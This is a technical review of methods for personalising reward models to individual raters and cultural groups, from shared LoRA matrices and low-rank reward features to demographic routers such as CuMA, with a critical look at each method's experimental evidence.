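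Σ_tail = σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

and the bias is of the order of (Σ_tail/N)^(1/4). If everybody's ideal change fits into the same r directions, the bias is zero. It grows as people's preferences spread over more directions, and extra labels do nothing to reduce it.

A higher rank lowers the bias but also makes B keep weaker directions. The bound gets worse as ν = σ_r²/N, the strength of the weakest direction that B keeps, shrinks. Weak directions are hard to estimate because few people's labels depend on them.

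### Five Reddit labellers

Liu and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which labellers compare summaries of Reddit posts. They took the five labellers with the most comparisons, cut each one's training data to 5,373 pairs to equalize the amounts, and tested on another 1,238 pairs per labeller. They compared P-ShareLoRA with a pooled adapter, fully separate adapters, and an earlier design that freezes the first 70% of the layers and trains the remaining 30% for each person.

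On Llama-3 8B, the best version of P-ShareLoRA reached a held-out accuracy of 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the state of the art. On GPT-J 6B, an older and weaker model, it reached 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. The short warm-up worked best on Llama, and the long one worked best on GPT-J.

The test set has 6,190 pairs, so the two gains amount to about 87 and 50 pairs. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10 to 20% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points. The Llama gain is then probably real for these five people, but the GPT-J gain could be due to chance. Reporting the best of three versions also inflates both gains a little.

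The larger problem is that these labellers are very different from a small cultural group. The case for sharing is strongest when labels are scarce, but each of the five labellers had more than 5,000 labels. They also all did the same narrow task of judging summaries, and there is less room for cultural disagreement about whether a summary is accurate and complete than about the values discussed in PRISM's conversations. Five people are also too few to show how well the method handles a wide range of preferences, which is where the bias should appear.

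### Which matrix should be common?

*HydraLoRA* (2024) uses the opposite layout, with one common A and several separate B matrices. The adapted layer is

W₀ + ω₁·B₁A + ω₂·B₂A + … + ω_N·B_N·A

Here W₀ is the frozen matrix. The shared A reduces each input to r numbers, and each B_i turns those numbers into a different change in the output. The weights ω_i control how much each B_i contributes. The designer chooses N, and the B matrices do not belong to particular people or cultures. A cultural version could assign one B matrix to each country, and if W₀ is square, this version would have the same number of parameters as P-ShareLoRA.

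*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) attributes most of the resemblance between the A matrices of separately trained adapters to their starting values. In its experiments, adapters for LLaMA2 7B learned either classification or summarisation, from identical or different random starting values. The A matrices were very similar when they had started out identical. With different starting values they had little in common, even when the task was the same, while the B matrices were relatively alike. These results weaken one argument for sharing a common A. Researchers who favour it point out that the A matrices of separately trained adapters resemble each other more than the B matrices do, and take this as a sign that A holds general knowledge.

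*SEQR* (2025), a study of how to choose among many adapters, argues for sharing A because it is more efficient. It cites earlier work in which adapters with a frozen or shared A performed at least as well as ordinary ones, and a theoretical analysis in which B accounts for most of the change that fine-tuning makes. If that analysis is right, sharing A should hurt groups little, because A contributes little to that change. Sharing B would help a group with few labels more, because B holds most of what the other groups have learned.

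The Reddit experiment fits this reading. Liu and colleagues also trained a version with a common A, and the common B beat it for all five labellers on both backbones. But by the same argument, a common B restricts each group more. Separate B matrices might do better for countries with plenty of labels and real disagreements. The experiment can't settle this because it covered only five people judging summaries.

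### When one group shapes the common matrix

Sharing B should help when groups need similar changes to the reward model, because the relevant direction in B can then be learned from all the groups' labels. Only W_i, which determines when to apply that direction, has to be learned separately for each group.

A shared B may fail a group whose preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose B has rank one and ten countries need changes of equal size, nine in the same output direction and the tenth at right angles to it. The squared strengths of the two directions are 9 and 1, so the best shared B keeps the majority's direction. The tenth country then gets none of the change it needs, because its W_i can only scale the majority's direction. Σ_tail/N is still only 0.1, because it averages the loss over all ten countries.

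Liu and colleagues' second version of their theorem applies to individual people and includes this loss as a separate term. The term is the squared distance between the person's ideal change and the nearest change that the common directions allow. In the example, it is 0 for nine countries and 1 for the tenth. A developer who looks only at average accuracy across countries could easily miss this loss.

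Rank two would add a second direction for the tenth country, but ν would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and only that country's labels would help estimate the new direction. A long warm-up could make estimating it even harder, because B would have converged to the majority's direction before personal training began.

Unequal numbers of labels add to the problem. The training objective sums the loss over all pairs, so a country with ten times as many labels influences B about ten times as much. Liu and colleagues avoided this by cutting every labeller to the same number of pairs. In PRISM, where the smaller samples average about a dozen people and the American sample has 300, the same rule would discard almost all the American and British labels. Giving every country equal total weight would keep them, but each person from a country with 12 participants would then count 25 times as much as an American,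 even if they rated carelessly.

Some groups can do worse under fully pooled training. Greek did worse under the pooled adapter on both versions of Llama, and Iraq's match with its survey answers fell from 86.35 to 83.80 in the joint *CultureRL* model, while the other eight countries improved. Neither paper establishes the cause. A common B shares less than full pooling does, because every group keeps a matrix of its own.

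A developer could check for such losses by training a separate adapter for each country and comparing its held-out accuracy with the shared design's. The developer should keep the separate adapter for any country where it is more accurate. This check is least reliable for the countries most at risk. Mexico appears to have 122 test pairs in PRISM, and with that few, a loss of three or four percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

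## Can a culture be represented by a small head on shared features?

Even with a common B matrix, each country has far more parameters of its own than a few dozen labels can determine. The smallest group part is a weight vector over shared reward features. If φ(x, y) is the list of features that the shared parameters compute for an answer, and w_g is group g's list of weights, the reward is

r_g(x, y) = w_g · φ(x, y)

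With eight features, each country has only eight parameters of its own, the weights w_g. In the simplest version, the features are a linear function of the backbone's hidden state h, so φ = Vᵀh, where V is a shared matrix with one column per feature. The reward is then h · (V w_g). V w_g is therefore an ordinary reward head with 4,096 entries, except that every country's head must be a linear combination of the same eight columns.

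Once the features are fixed, fitting w_g is logistic regression on the differences φ(A) − φ(B). This problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as adapter training can.

### Four ways to learn the features

Three teams independently proposed this design in 2025, and a fourth had proposed a similar one in 2024. All four teams designed for individuals. To use the design for countries, a developer would replace each person's identifier in the data with their country's.

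| Design | Network that computes the features | What training changes, apart from the weights | Permitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Gemma 1.1 2B | The whole network | Any numbers |
| LoRe, as tested | A frozen reward model | The matrix V | Non-negative, summing to one |
| Reward factorization | Qwen 2.5 0.5B with a linear head | The feature network, from a calculated starting point | Any numbers, with a penalty on large ones |
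| PAL | A frozen pretrained model with a small network on top | The small network and a set of prototypes | Non-negative, summing to one |

Barreto and colleagues build their reward-feature model by replacing the language model's final layer with one output per feature, and they train the whole model together with the raters' weights. Bose and colleagues learn only V in the version of LoRe they tested, but they also describe a version that replaces V with a small neural network. LoRe averages each person's loss before summing across people, so people with many labels do not dominate V.

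Learning features and weights together is harder than fitting weights alone, because the loss depends on their product and has many local minima. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) address this by calculating a good starting point. They make a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer pair, and enter 1 where the person preferred the first answer and 0 where they preferred the second. A singular value decomposition finds the strongest patterns in the table and gives a first estimate of both weights and features. They then train the network to reproduce those features, and refine both the weights and the features with the Bradley–Terry loss. Without this starting point, results varied much more between training runs.

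The table is useful only if several people judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants did not, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model simulate them and produce 50 judgments per prompt. Grouping PRISM by country would not solve the problem, because people in different countries did not judge the same pairs either.

### PAL's prototypes and ideal points

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950: people prefer whichever option is closest to their ideal. PAL has K shared prototypes, p₁ to p_K, and person i's ideal point is a mixture of them:

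a_i = w_i1·p₁ + w_i2·p₂ + … + w_iK·p_K

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. In the version called Model A, a shared network f places answers and ideal points in the same space, and the reward falls with the squared distance between them:

r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖²

An ideal point can express a preference for a moderate amount of a feature. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, a person whose ideal is 0.7 prefers an answer at 0.6 to answers at 0.2 and 1.0. A single weight on formality can't represent this preference because it can only favour more formality or less. Two weights are enough if the features include both formality t and its square, because −(t − 0.7)² equals −t² + 1.4t plus a constant, and the constant cancels when the model compares two answers.

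Model B makes the ideal depend on the prompt. Shared functions g₁ to g_K turn the prompt into prototypes, and the reward is an inner product:

r_i(x, y) = f(y) · (w_i1·g₁(x) + … + w_iK·g_K(x))

Multiplying out the bracket gives a weighted sum of the terms f(y) · g_k(x). Each term is a shared feature, so Model B is a special case of the common form, as Bose and colleagues point out. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also reimplements PAL with an inner product instead of the distance.

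Because the weights form a mixture, every ideal point lies between the prototypes. Barreto and colleagues note that PAL therefore cannot represent a person whose ideal lies outside that region. It would also be unable to represent a country whose tastes are stronger than any prototype's.

PAL works well on disagreements that Chen and colleagues built into the data. When they put colour filters on images so that two simulated groups preferred different colours, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, extra prototypes barely changed accuracy, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the labellers had followed a strict rubric and kept their jobs only if they agreed with the researchers often enough. In the published version, Chen, Chen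 and colleagues (2025) report that PAL is 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method on these summaries for people in the training data, and 36% more accurate for new people. The previous method uses a different architecture, so this comparison does not show how much the extra prototypes contribute.

### Likes, dislikes and negative weights

Suppose the first feature measures formality and the second measures humour. Answer 1 is formal, with features (2, 0), and answer 2 is funny, with features (0, 2).

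| Group's weights | Score of answer 1 | Score of answer 2 | Gap | Probability of preferring answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |

The group in the bottom row dislikes formality, so it needs a negative weight on that feature, which LoRe and PAL do not permit. If weights must be non-negative and sum to one, they have the form (w, 1 − w), with w between 0 and 1. A group can still favour answer 2 by putting most of its weight on humour. But no group can prefer a plain answer with features (0, 0) to the formal one, because the formal answer's reward minus the plain answer's is 2w, which is never negative. The group that dislikes formality should choose the plain answer 73% of the time. With only one feature, every group's weight must be 1, so all groups get the same reward.

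Adding the negative of formality as a third feature fixes this. If the features are formality, humour and minus formality, all multiplied by 1.5 so that the weights can sum to one, the weights (0, 0.67, 0.33) reproduce the group that dislikes formality. The weights (0.77, 0.13, 0.10) reproduce the other group, whose small weight on minus formality cancels part of its weight on formality. LoRe learns its own columns, so training can find such a negative if there is a spare column. The restriction therefore matters most when there are few features.

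*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 simulated people with likes and dislikes among ten concepts, mostly of style. It compared LoRe with a similar model whose weights can be negative, after fixing a formatting bug in LoRe's code that had affected its published accuracies. With one feature, LoRe was right 51% of the time, about chance, while the other model was right 89% of the time. With two features, LoRe also reached 89%, as the argument predicts. A single signed number per person would not do so well if the simulated people's tastes differed in ten unrelated ways, so most of their disagreement must lie along a single dimension.

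### Can a feature be named after a cultural value?

It is tempting to look at the answers that score highest on a feature, call the feature "respect for authority", and read each country's weight as its attachment to that value. The mathematics does not support this. Take any invertible matrix R, and replace V with VR and every w with R⁻¹w. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

and no score changes. In the example, formality and humour can be replaced by their sum and their difference:

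| | Formality, humour | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Features of answer 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Features of answer 2 | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Weights of the group that likes formality | (1, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Weights of the group that dislikes it | (−0.5, 1) | (0.25, −0.75) |

In the left column the groups disagree only about the first feature, and in the right column only about the second. Both columns give the same four scores, so no preference label can show which description is right, and training may arrive at either.

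Even with a single shared feature, the labels don't determine its sign. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which gives each expert a positive or negative trust weight on one shared reward, proves that the labels determine the reward only up to a shift and a nonzero scaling factor. That factor can be negative, so flipping the signs of the reward and all the trust weights fits the labels equally well. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) has a similar result for rewards that are linear in several hidden variables. Under its assumptions, the variables that people share can be recovered only up to an invertible transformation.

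Restricting the weights removes some of this freedom. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the squared length of the weight vectors to stop weights or features from growing very large, but rotating the features leaves those lengths unchanged. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one rules out most rotations, but features can still be swapped, and can also be stretched in some cases if no group puts all its weight on a single feature.

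A statement such as "Japan's weight on feature 3 is 0.8" therefore means nothing by itself, and only a group's complete head, V w_g, and the scores it produces can be interpreted. To find out whether two countries' rewards treat respect for authority differently, a developer could write pairs of answers that differ only in how much respect for authority they show, then compare the score gaps between the two countries.

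Shenfeld and colleagues did name their features, with some success. They calculated the features' principal components, the directions in which the answers vary most, and asked GPT-4 to describe what separated the answers at the two ends of each component. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble attributes they had used to create the data. Principal components do not depend on how the features are rotated, but they change if one feature is rescaled. Real cultural data also has no list of true attributes to check the names against.

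Another approach starts with a named concept and looks for its direction in the hidden state. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in a quality such as fluency, then averaged the differences between their hidden states. When a second language model wrote the texts from the same prompts, the directions changed. Across six concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.67, where 1 means identical. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Sampling noise does not explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's texts had a similarity of 0.85 or more. The links they were trying to measure between the concepts and the shared reward were much weaker, at 0.03 to 0.08. A developer who looks for "collectivism" this way should at least repeat the search with texts from several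 models.

### The reward-feature model on simulated people

Barreto and colleagues tested their model mainly on simulated people, so they could control how much these people disagreed. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons, and calculated 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person likes or dislikes each property, which gives 8,192 possible people. Between 20 and 100 of them labelled the training pairs, and the test used 500 others. The reward-feature model had no access to the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from the labels.

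The table shows accuracy for the new people after 60 raters had labelled the training data and each new person had labelled ten pairs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.6 |
| New personal head on the pooled model's backbone | 62.9 |
| Personal weights with a shared three-layer network on a frozen backbone | 55.4 |
| Reward-feature model with 32 features | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o, with the ten labels in the prompt | about 50 |

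Accuracy rose with the number of raters and reached about 77% when each new person labelled 30 pairs. With only five labels per person, it was 58.9%, lower than the pooled model's, so a personal head can reduce accuracy when labels are very scarce.

The failure of the two chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten examples give little basis for inferring that someone likes alliteration and dislikes adverbs, and both models date from 2024. In a follow-up test with a simulated person who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63.4% without examples and 62.0% with ten, which suggests that it applied a default standard for good answers and made little use of the examples.

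The comparison between the two kinds of personal head matters more for culture. A new head on the pooled model's backbone gained almost nothing, while the reward-feature model, which learned its features from data that identified the raters, gained eight points. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without regard to who is judging do not capture how people differ. If so, a developer cannot just add a head for each country to an ordinary reward model. But the head on the pooled backbone also has 1,024 weights to learn from ten labels, while the reward-feature model's head has 32. Some of the eight points may come from having fewer weights to fit, and a test with several hundred labels per person would show how many.

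Another experiment comes closer to testing groups, using existing reward models in place of individual people, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on a second dataset, PersonalLLM. Each model had learned from many human labels, so it represents the average taste of some population. Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, trained on all the models but one, and fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 labels. The reward-feature model matched or beat both the pooled model and the new head in most cases. Its advantage would be smaller on everyday data, where most pairs cause less disagreement.

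They also tested whether the rewards help to choose answers. For each prompt, the pooled model picked the best of up to 40 answers by two larger Gemma models, and so did a personal model fitted to 30 labels. The simulated people preferred the personal model's choice more often, and its lead grew with the number of answers.

### Reward factorization and 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also began with simulated people, using GPT-4o to play 84 users with two traits each, such as a taste for formal and concise answers. The table shows how often these users preferred the personalised answers to the original ones. Variational preference learning (VPL) is an earlier method in which a network summarises a person's labels as a list of numbers.

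| Labels from the new user | Reward factorization | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The method uses the user's earlier answers to choose each question, picking the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. A country's developers could use it to decide which pairs to pay people to label.

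On their version of PRISM, in which a language model made the judgments, accuracy improved little beyond six features when each user supplied 40 labels. They also compared their method with using the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for their ideal chatbot. Answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time, while answers from reward factorization won 76.7% of the time after five labels.

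The study with real people was small, with 28 volunteers. Each judged 15 pairs of answers to set their weights, then 15 more pairs, each comparing a personalised answer with GPT-4o's default answer. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent.

The result does not show that the personal weights were responsible. Shenfeld and colleagues made the personalised answers by rewriting the default answer in many styles and picking the rewrite with the highest personal score. A pooled reward model choosing from the same rewrites might also have beaten GPT-4o's default, but they did not test one. The volunteers were science and engineering graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, so the study provides little evidence about differences between cultures.

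### What no choice of weights can add

Suppose a Korean student asks for help with a message to a professor, and two answers differ only in the politeness of their verb endings. If the backbone gives both the same hidden state, their features are the same, so w_g · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is zero for every w_g. The model then gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in every country, however many Koreans label the pair. If the hidden states differ only slightly, a huge weight could separate them, but it would also magnify any noise in that direction.

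The distinction may instead be present in the hidden state but absent from the features. This happens easily, because V learns only what helps to predict the training labels. If the training raters were all British or American and none of them cared about verb endings, V can predict their labels without a column that represents verb endings.

If the features are the problem, retraining V with Korean labels may be enough, but if the backbone is the problem, the developer has to change it, with an adapter or by training the whole network as Barreto and colleagues do. A developer with plenty of labels from one country could tell which by fitting a full reward head with 4,096 weights. If that head clearly outperforms one fitted on the eight shared features, V is missing useful information. If an adapter does better still, the backbone is probably missing some too.

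A group's weights are also the same for every prompt. People in a country may want formality in letters to officials but not in advice about family quarrels. The shared features depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so they can capture this difference, but they need separate features for formality in official letters and in family advice. Each such distinction takes up a feature and adds a weight to estimate from each country's labels.

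## How does a router choose adapters from a person's background?

A weight vector applies the same weights to a person or country on every prompt. A router can use both the prompt and the person's background, so it can send a Brazilian's questions about religion and algebra through different adapters. CuMA, an answer-writing model from Sun and colleagues, routes this way using a written demographic profile. Nobody has yet shown that the same routing improves a reward model.

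### From a profile to two adapters

CuMA starts with a text profile that lists a person's age, gender, country, education, religion, ethnicity and employment, always in that order. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, turns the profile into a list of 1,024 numbers, called e_d. The embedding model and the backbone stay frozen.

The router is a small network with two layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it reads the backbone's hidden state h together with e_d, and gives each of eight LoRA adapters a score:

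s = router([h ; e_d])

Only the two adapters with the highest scores, i and j, change the layer's output:

output = W₀h + g_i · B_iA_i h + g_j · B_jA_j h

Here W₀ is the frozen matrix, and g_i and g_j are positive weights calculated from the scores. The adapters have rank 64 and sit on two of the matrices in every attention layer.

The router learns along with the adapters, from the same labels. Routers trained this way tend to settle on a few favourites, because an adapter that is active early gets more training and so becomes a better choice. CuMA therefore adds a load-balancing term to the loss:

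0.01 · 8 · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f₈P₈)

f_i is the share of selections that go to adapter i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. If the router uses all eight adapters equally, the part after 0.01 equals 1. If it uses only two, it equals 4. The term rewards even use overall, but it does not require different cultures to use different adapters.

### The main results

On WorldValuesBench, the models had to predict which option a survey respondent chose. On Community Alignment, they had to pick which of four answers an annotator preferred, so random guessing would get 25% right. The table shows the results on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The earth mover's distance measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to shift along the answer scale to match people's real answers, so lower is better.

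| Model | Trainable parameters (% of backbone) | WorldValuesBench accuracy (%) | Earth mover's distance | Community Alignment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, profile in the prompt | 0 | 34.92 | 0.286 | 32.80 |
| One LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 0.37 | 40.06 | 0.270 | 38.53 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 45.54 | 0.223 | 49.50 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31 | 45.36 | 0.279 | 52.80 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53 | 49.02 | 0.198 | 55.40 |
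| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15 | 50.64 | 0.188 | 57.20 |

CuMA leads by about five points on the survey and four on preferences. The survey test set has roughly 45,000 examples, so sampling error cannot explain a five-point gap. Differences between training runs might explain some of it, since Sun and colleagues report a single run for their main experiments.

The models have different numbers of trainable parameters. The larger CuMA has 11 times as many as the single LoRA adapter and 1.8 times as many as HydraLoRA, which has one common A matrix and several B matrices. But the smaller CuMA has fewer than HydraLoRA and still beats it by 3.7 points on the survey. Because the two CuMA versions differ only in rank, comparing their totals shows how the parameters divide. The routers have about 1.16% as many parameters as the backbone in both versions, and the adapters in the smaller one have only 0.37%.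 Those eight adapters together therefore have as many parameters as the single LoRA adapter. Since the smaller CuMA is still nine points more accurate than the single adapter, the number of adapter parameters can't be the reason.

The single LoRA adapter may be a weak baseline. On the Llama-3.1-8B backbone, it reached 34.30% on the survey after training, while the untrained model with the profile in its prompt reached 37.06%. Training on half a million survey answers should not make a model worse at the survey, so either the training went badly or this baseline was not given the profile. The LoRA figure for Community Alignment is also the same on both backbones to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Full fine-tuning and HydraLoRA are safer comparisons.

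For written answers, GPT-4o used the user's profile to compare each model's answer with the untrained model's. It preferred CuMA's answer 78.2% of the time on Community Alignment and 76.8% on PRISM, against 68.5% and 65.2% for full fine-tuning. GPT-4o had also supplied the rewards in training, so the same model both trained and judged these models. CuMA's lead was about as large when the training used people's recorded choices instead (77.5% against 66.8% on Community Alignment).

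### The mean-collapse argument

Sun and colleagues explain CuMA's advantage by what they call mean collapse. A dense model, in which every input uses the same parameters, supposedly has to settle on an average when cultures conflict. Their proof takes two groups whose answers follow bell curves centred on μ₁ and μ₂, with population shares π₁ and π₂, and fits one bell curve to everybody. The best fit has its centre at

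μ = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

and its variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their centres.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a ten-point scale. One group's answers centre on 2 and the other's on 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted curve centres on 5, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. But answers near 5 are only about 2% as common as answers near 2, by the formula in the proof, 2 · exp(−δ²/8) with δ = 6.

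The calculation is correct, but it describes a model that does not know who is answering. Let d be 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. A dense model that can read d can predict a centre of

μ(d) = 2 + 6d

which is right for both groups. It has two parameters, both shared, and no adapters. The proof removes d from the dense model and gives it to CuMA, so it shows the value of knowing the group and not the value of separate adapters.

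The restriction to one bell curve does not apply to language models either, because they give every answer option its own probability. Even without a profile, a language model could put half the probability near 2 and half near 8. That would predict any one person's answer poorly, but the predictions would not collapse to the middle.

A weaker version of the argument could still be true. Conflicting labels from different groups pull shared parameters in different directions, which may make a dense model harder to train even if it can represent every group. Only experiments can show how much this matters.

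### Did the dense models read the profile?

The dense models probably saw the profile too, since the prompt templates for all three datasets include it and make no exception for them. If so, the proof does not apply to them. If they did not see it, CuMA had information that they lacked, and we can learn little about routing from the comparison.

The profile reaches CuMA twice, once through the router and once through the prompt. Sun and colleagues removed each in turn on Qwen3-8B:

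| Version | Profile in the router | Profile in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CuMA | Yes | Yes | 50.64 | 0.188 |
| Without demographic routing | No | Yes | 47.08 | 0.197 |
| Without semantic routing | Yes | No | 44.26 | 0.306 |
| Without either | No | No | 32.15 | 0.352 |

The third version, misleadingly named "without semantic routing", replaces the profile in the prompt with a generic instruction. This lowers accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 3.6 points when the profile is removed from the router. The ordinary method of describing the person in the prompt therefore contributes more than the new method of giving the profile to the router.

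Demographic routing also has little effect on the distance from people's real answers, which is the most direct test for mean collapse. Removing this routing raises the distance only from 0.188 to 0.197, still well below the 0.223 of full fine-tuning. Removing the load-balancing term as well raises the distance to 0.266, close to HydraLoRA's 0.279. Much of CuMA's advantage on this measure may come from using all eight adapters evenly, regardless of the person's background.

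In another test, all eight adapters contributed to every answer, which Sun and colleagues consider effectively a dense model. Its accuracy was 48.08%, about halfway between full fine-tuning and CuMA. Choosing only two adapters seems to help, but the version using all eight did not collapse.

CuMA's predictions also have lower reported entropy than those of dense models (1.17, against about 1.38), meaning that CuMA spreads its probability less widely. This is weak evidence, because an overconfident model also has low entropy. If people with the same profile disagree, a good prediction should be spread out.

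### A dense model that tells groups apart

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) show that a dense model doesn't have to average across groups. They trained a single LoRA adapter for 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Democrats and college graduates, and named the group in the prompt. Their loss was the KL divergence from the group's real answer distribution to the model's predicted one, the same objective that the mean-collapse proof uses.

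On Llama-2-7B, the distance between predicted and real answers to survey questions about new topics fell from 0.173 with the best prompt to 0.106 with the adapter. Predicting an even spread over the options scores 0.178, and the unavoidable error from sampling the respondents is 0.031. The adapter improved predictions for all 22 groups, closing between 38% and 54% of the gap between the prompted model and this lower limit in each group.

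A model's predictions can get closer to every group's answers without the model learning to distinguish the groups, so Suh and colleagues also compared its predictions for one group with the real answers of others. Among people, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. The trained model's predictions followed this pattern, even though its training included only two of the six education groups, while the untrained model's did not. The trained model also did nearly as well on groups left out of training, closing 43% of the gap on average.

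These were American groups, and countries may conflict more sharply. About half of the gap remained. A router might close more of it, but a fair test would compare it with a dense adapter that receives the same profiles and has a similar number of trainable parameters.

### What the held-out profiles were

To test CuMA on people unlike those in its training data, Sun and colleagues held some WorldValuesBench profiles out of training. Average accuracy across nine cultural regions was 48.06%, compared with 50.18% when training included those profiles. The drop was smallest for English-speaking countries (1.7 points) and largest for African-Islamic ones (2.4 points).

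According to the CuMA paper's appendix, each held-out profile combines attributes such as age, gender and education within a country that appears in the training data. For example, the training data might lack Egyptian women in their thirties with a degree but include Egyptian women in their forties with one, and Egyptian men in their thirties. The result shows that CuMA can fill gaps between similar profiles. The paper calls this generalisation to unseen cultures, but showing that would require a harder test that leaves out whole countries or regions.

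The test does help with a different worry, that the model might use a detailed profile to recognise individual people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that models with the kind of prediction head that reward models use did this. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, with each rater's age, gender, race and education in the input.

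Profiles improved predictions when the raters in the test had also been in the training data. An ID number improved predictions much more, and adding the profile to the ID gave no further improvement. Neither helped noticeably with new raters. The profiles had mainly helped with people whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model had been using the profile to identify individual raters.

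CuMA lost only about two points on held-out profiles, so recognising individual people cannot explain most of its accuracy. Country may explain why its results differ from those of Orlikowski and colleagues, whose raters were all American, since CuMA's profiles come from 65 countries. Testing a version of CuMA given only the country would show whether age, education and the other attributes add to its accuracy.

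### Do the adapters match cultures?

When Sun and colleagues plotted which adapters each country uses, the countries grouped into familiar regions, such as a Confucian and an African-Islamic one. They take this as a sign that the router learned shared values. However, the frozen embedding model was trained on ordinary text, and it may already have placed Egypt near Jordan before the router was trained on any survey answers. Plotting the profile embeddings alone would show how much of this grouping comes from the embedding model.

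They also measured how often different demographic groups activate the same adapters for the same question. The overlap was 76.4% for mathematics problems and 18.2% for value questions, so the router does share adapters more where everyone needs the same answer. Two random pairs from eight adapters would overlap by 25% on average, or 18% if overlap is defined as the number of shared adapters divided by the number that either group uses. The overlap on value questions is thus no higher than expected by chance. Similar countries may still share adapters, but this average alone is no evidence that they do.

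### Routing individual raters

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, use a router for a task closer to reward modelling. Their model, DEM-MoE, predicts the rating that a particular person gives a text. It joins three lists of numbers, one for the text, one for the individual rater and one for the rater's demographic attributes:

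x = [e_text ; e_rater ; e_demographics]

A linear layer scores the experts, which here are small networks rather than LoRA adapters. The two or three highest-scoring experts process x, and a final linear layer turns the weighted sum of their outputs into a rating.

The table compares DEM-MoE's average error with that of five other models, calculated separately for each demographic attribute.

| Dataset | Texts | Raters | Result for DEM-MoE |
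|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 107,620 | 17,172 | Best for every attribute |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | Best for every attribute except race |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 2,230 | 589 | Best for every attribute except gender, where it ties |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | Ties with the best for gender and education |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 | Worse than a fine-tuned Llama |

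DEM-MoE does best where raters disagree a lot and their demographics help predict how. In the safety data, demographics predict little, so the router has little useful information. This is a concern for reward models because the safety data is the only one of the five sets in which people judged a chatbot's answers.

Xu and colleagues argue that DEM-MoE succeeds because of its structure rather than its size, since some weaker models have more than its 2.5 million trainable parameters. But Jury Learning, the dense model most similar to it, has only 0.5 million. DEM-MoE also learns a separate embedding for each rater, and in four of the five datasets at least 85% of the raters in the test set appear in the training data. Some of its advantage may therefore come from what it learned about individual raters. Removing the rater embedding and testing on new raters would show how well the demographic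 part works alone.

Different experts become active for different groups, especially by race in the politeness data. However, the training loss includes a term for how much expert use differs between groups, and Xu and colleagues measure specialisation by the same difference. The pattern is therefore partly a result of the loss rather than of differences between raters alone.

### People who belong to several groups

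A router can use a person's whole profile, whereas one adapter per country uses only the country. DEM-MoE's router uses the profile in a limited way, because its scores are linear and each attribute adds a fixed amount to an expert's score. If being under 30 adds 2 and having a degree adds 1, being a young graduate adds 3, even if young graduates judge texts quite differently from other young people and other graduates. The experts can still learn some combinations of attributes, because they also receive the full profile.

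Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not represent such combinations explicitly and suggest routing in stages or learning joint embeddings. CuMA's embedding model processes all the attributes together and its router has two layers, so the router can in principle give a combination its own score. It still needs training examples of that combination or similar ones, and there will be few for small minorities within small countries.

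### Missing, wrong and revealing profiles

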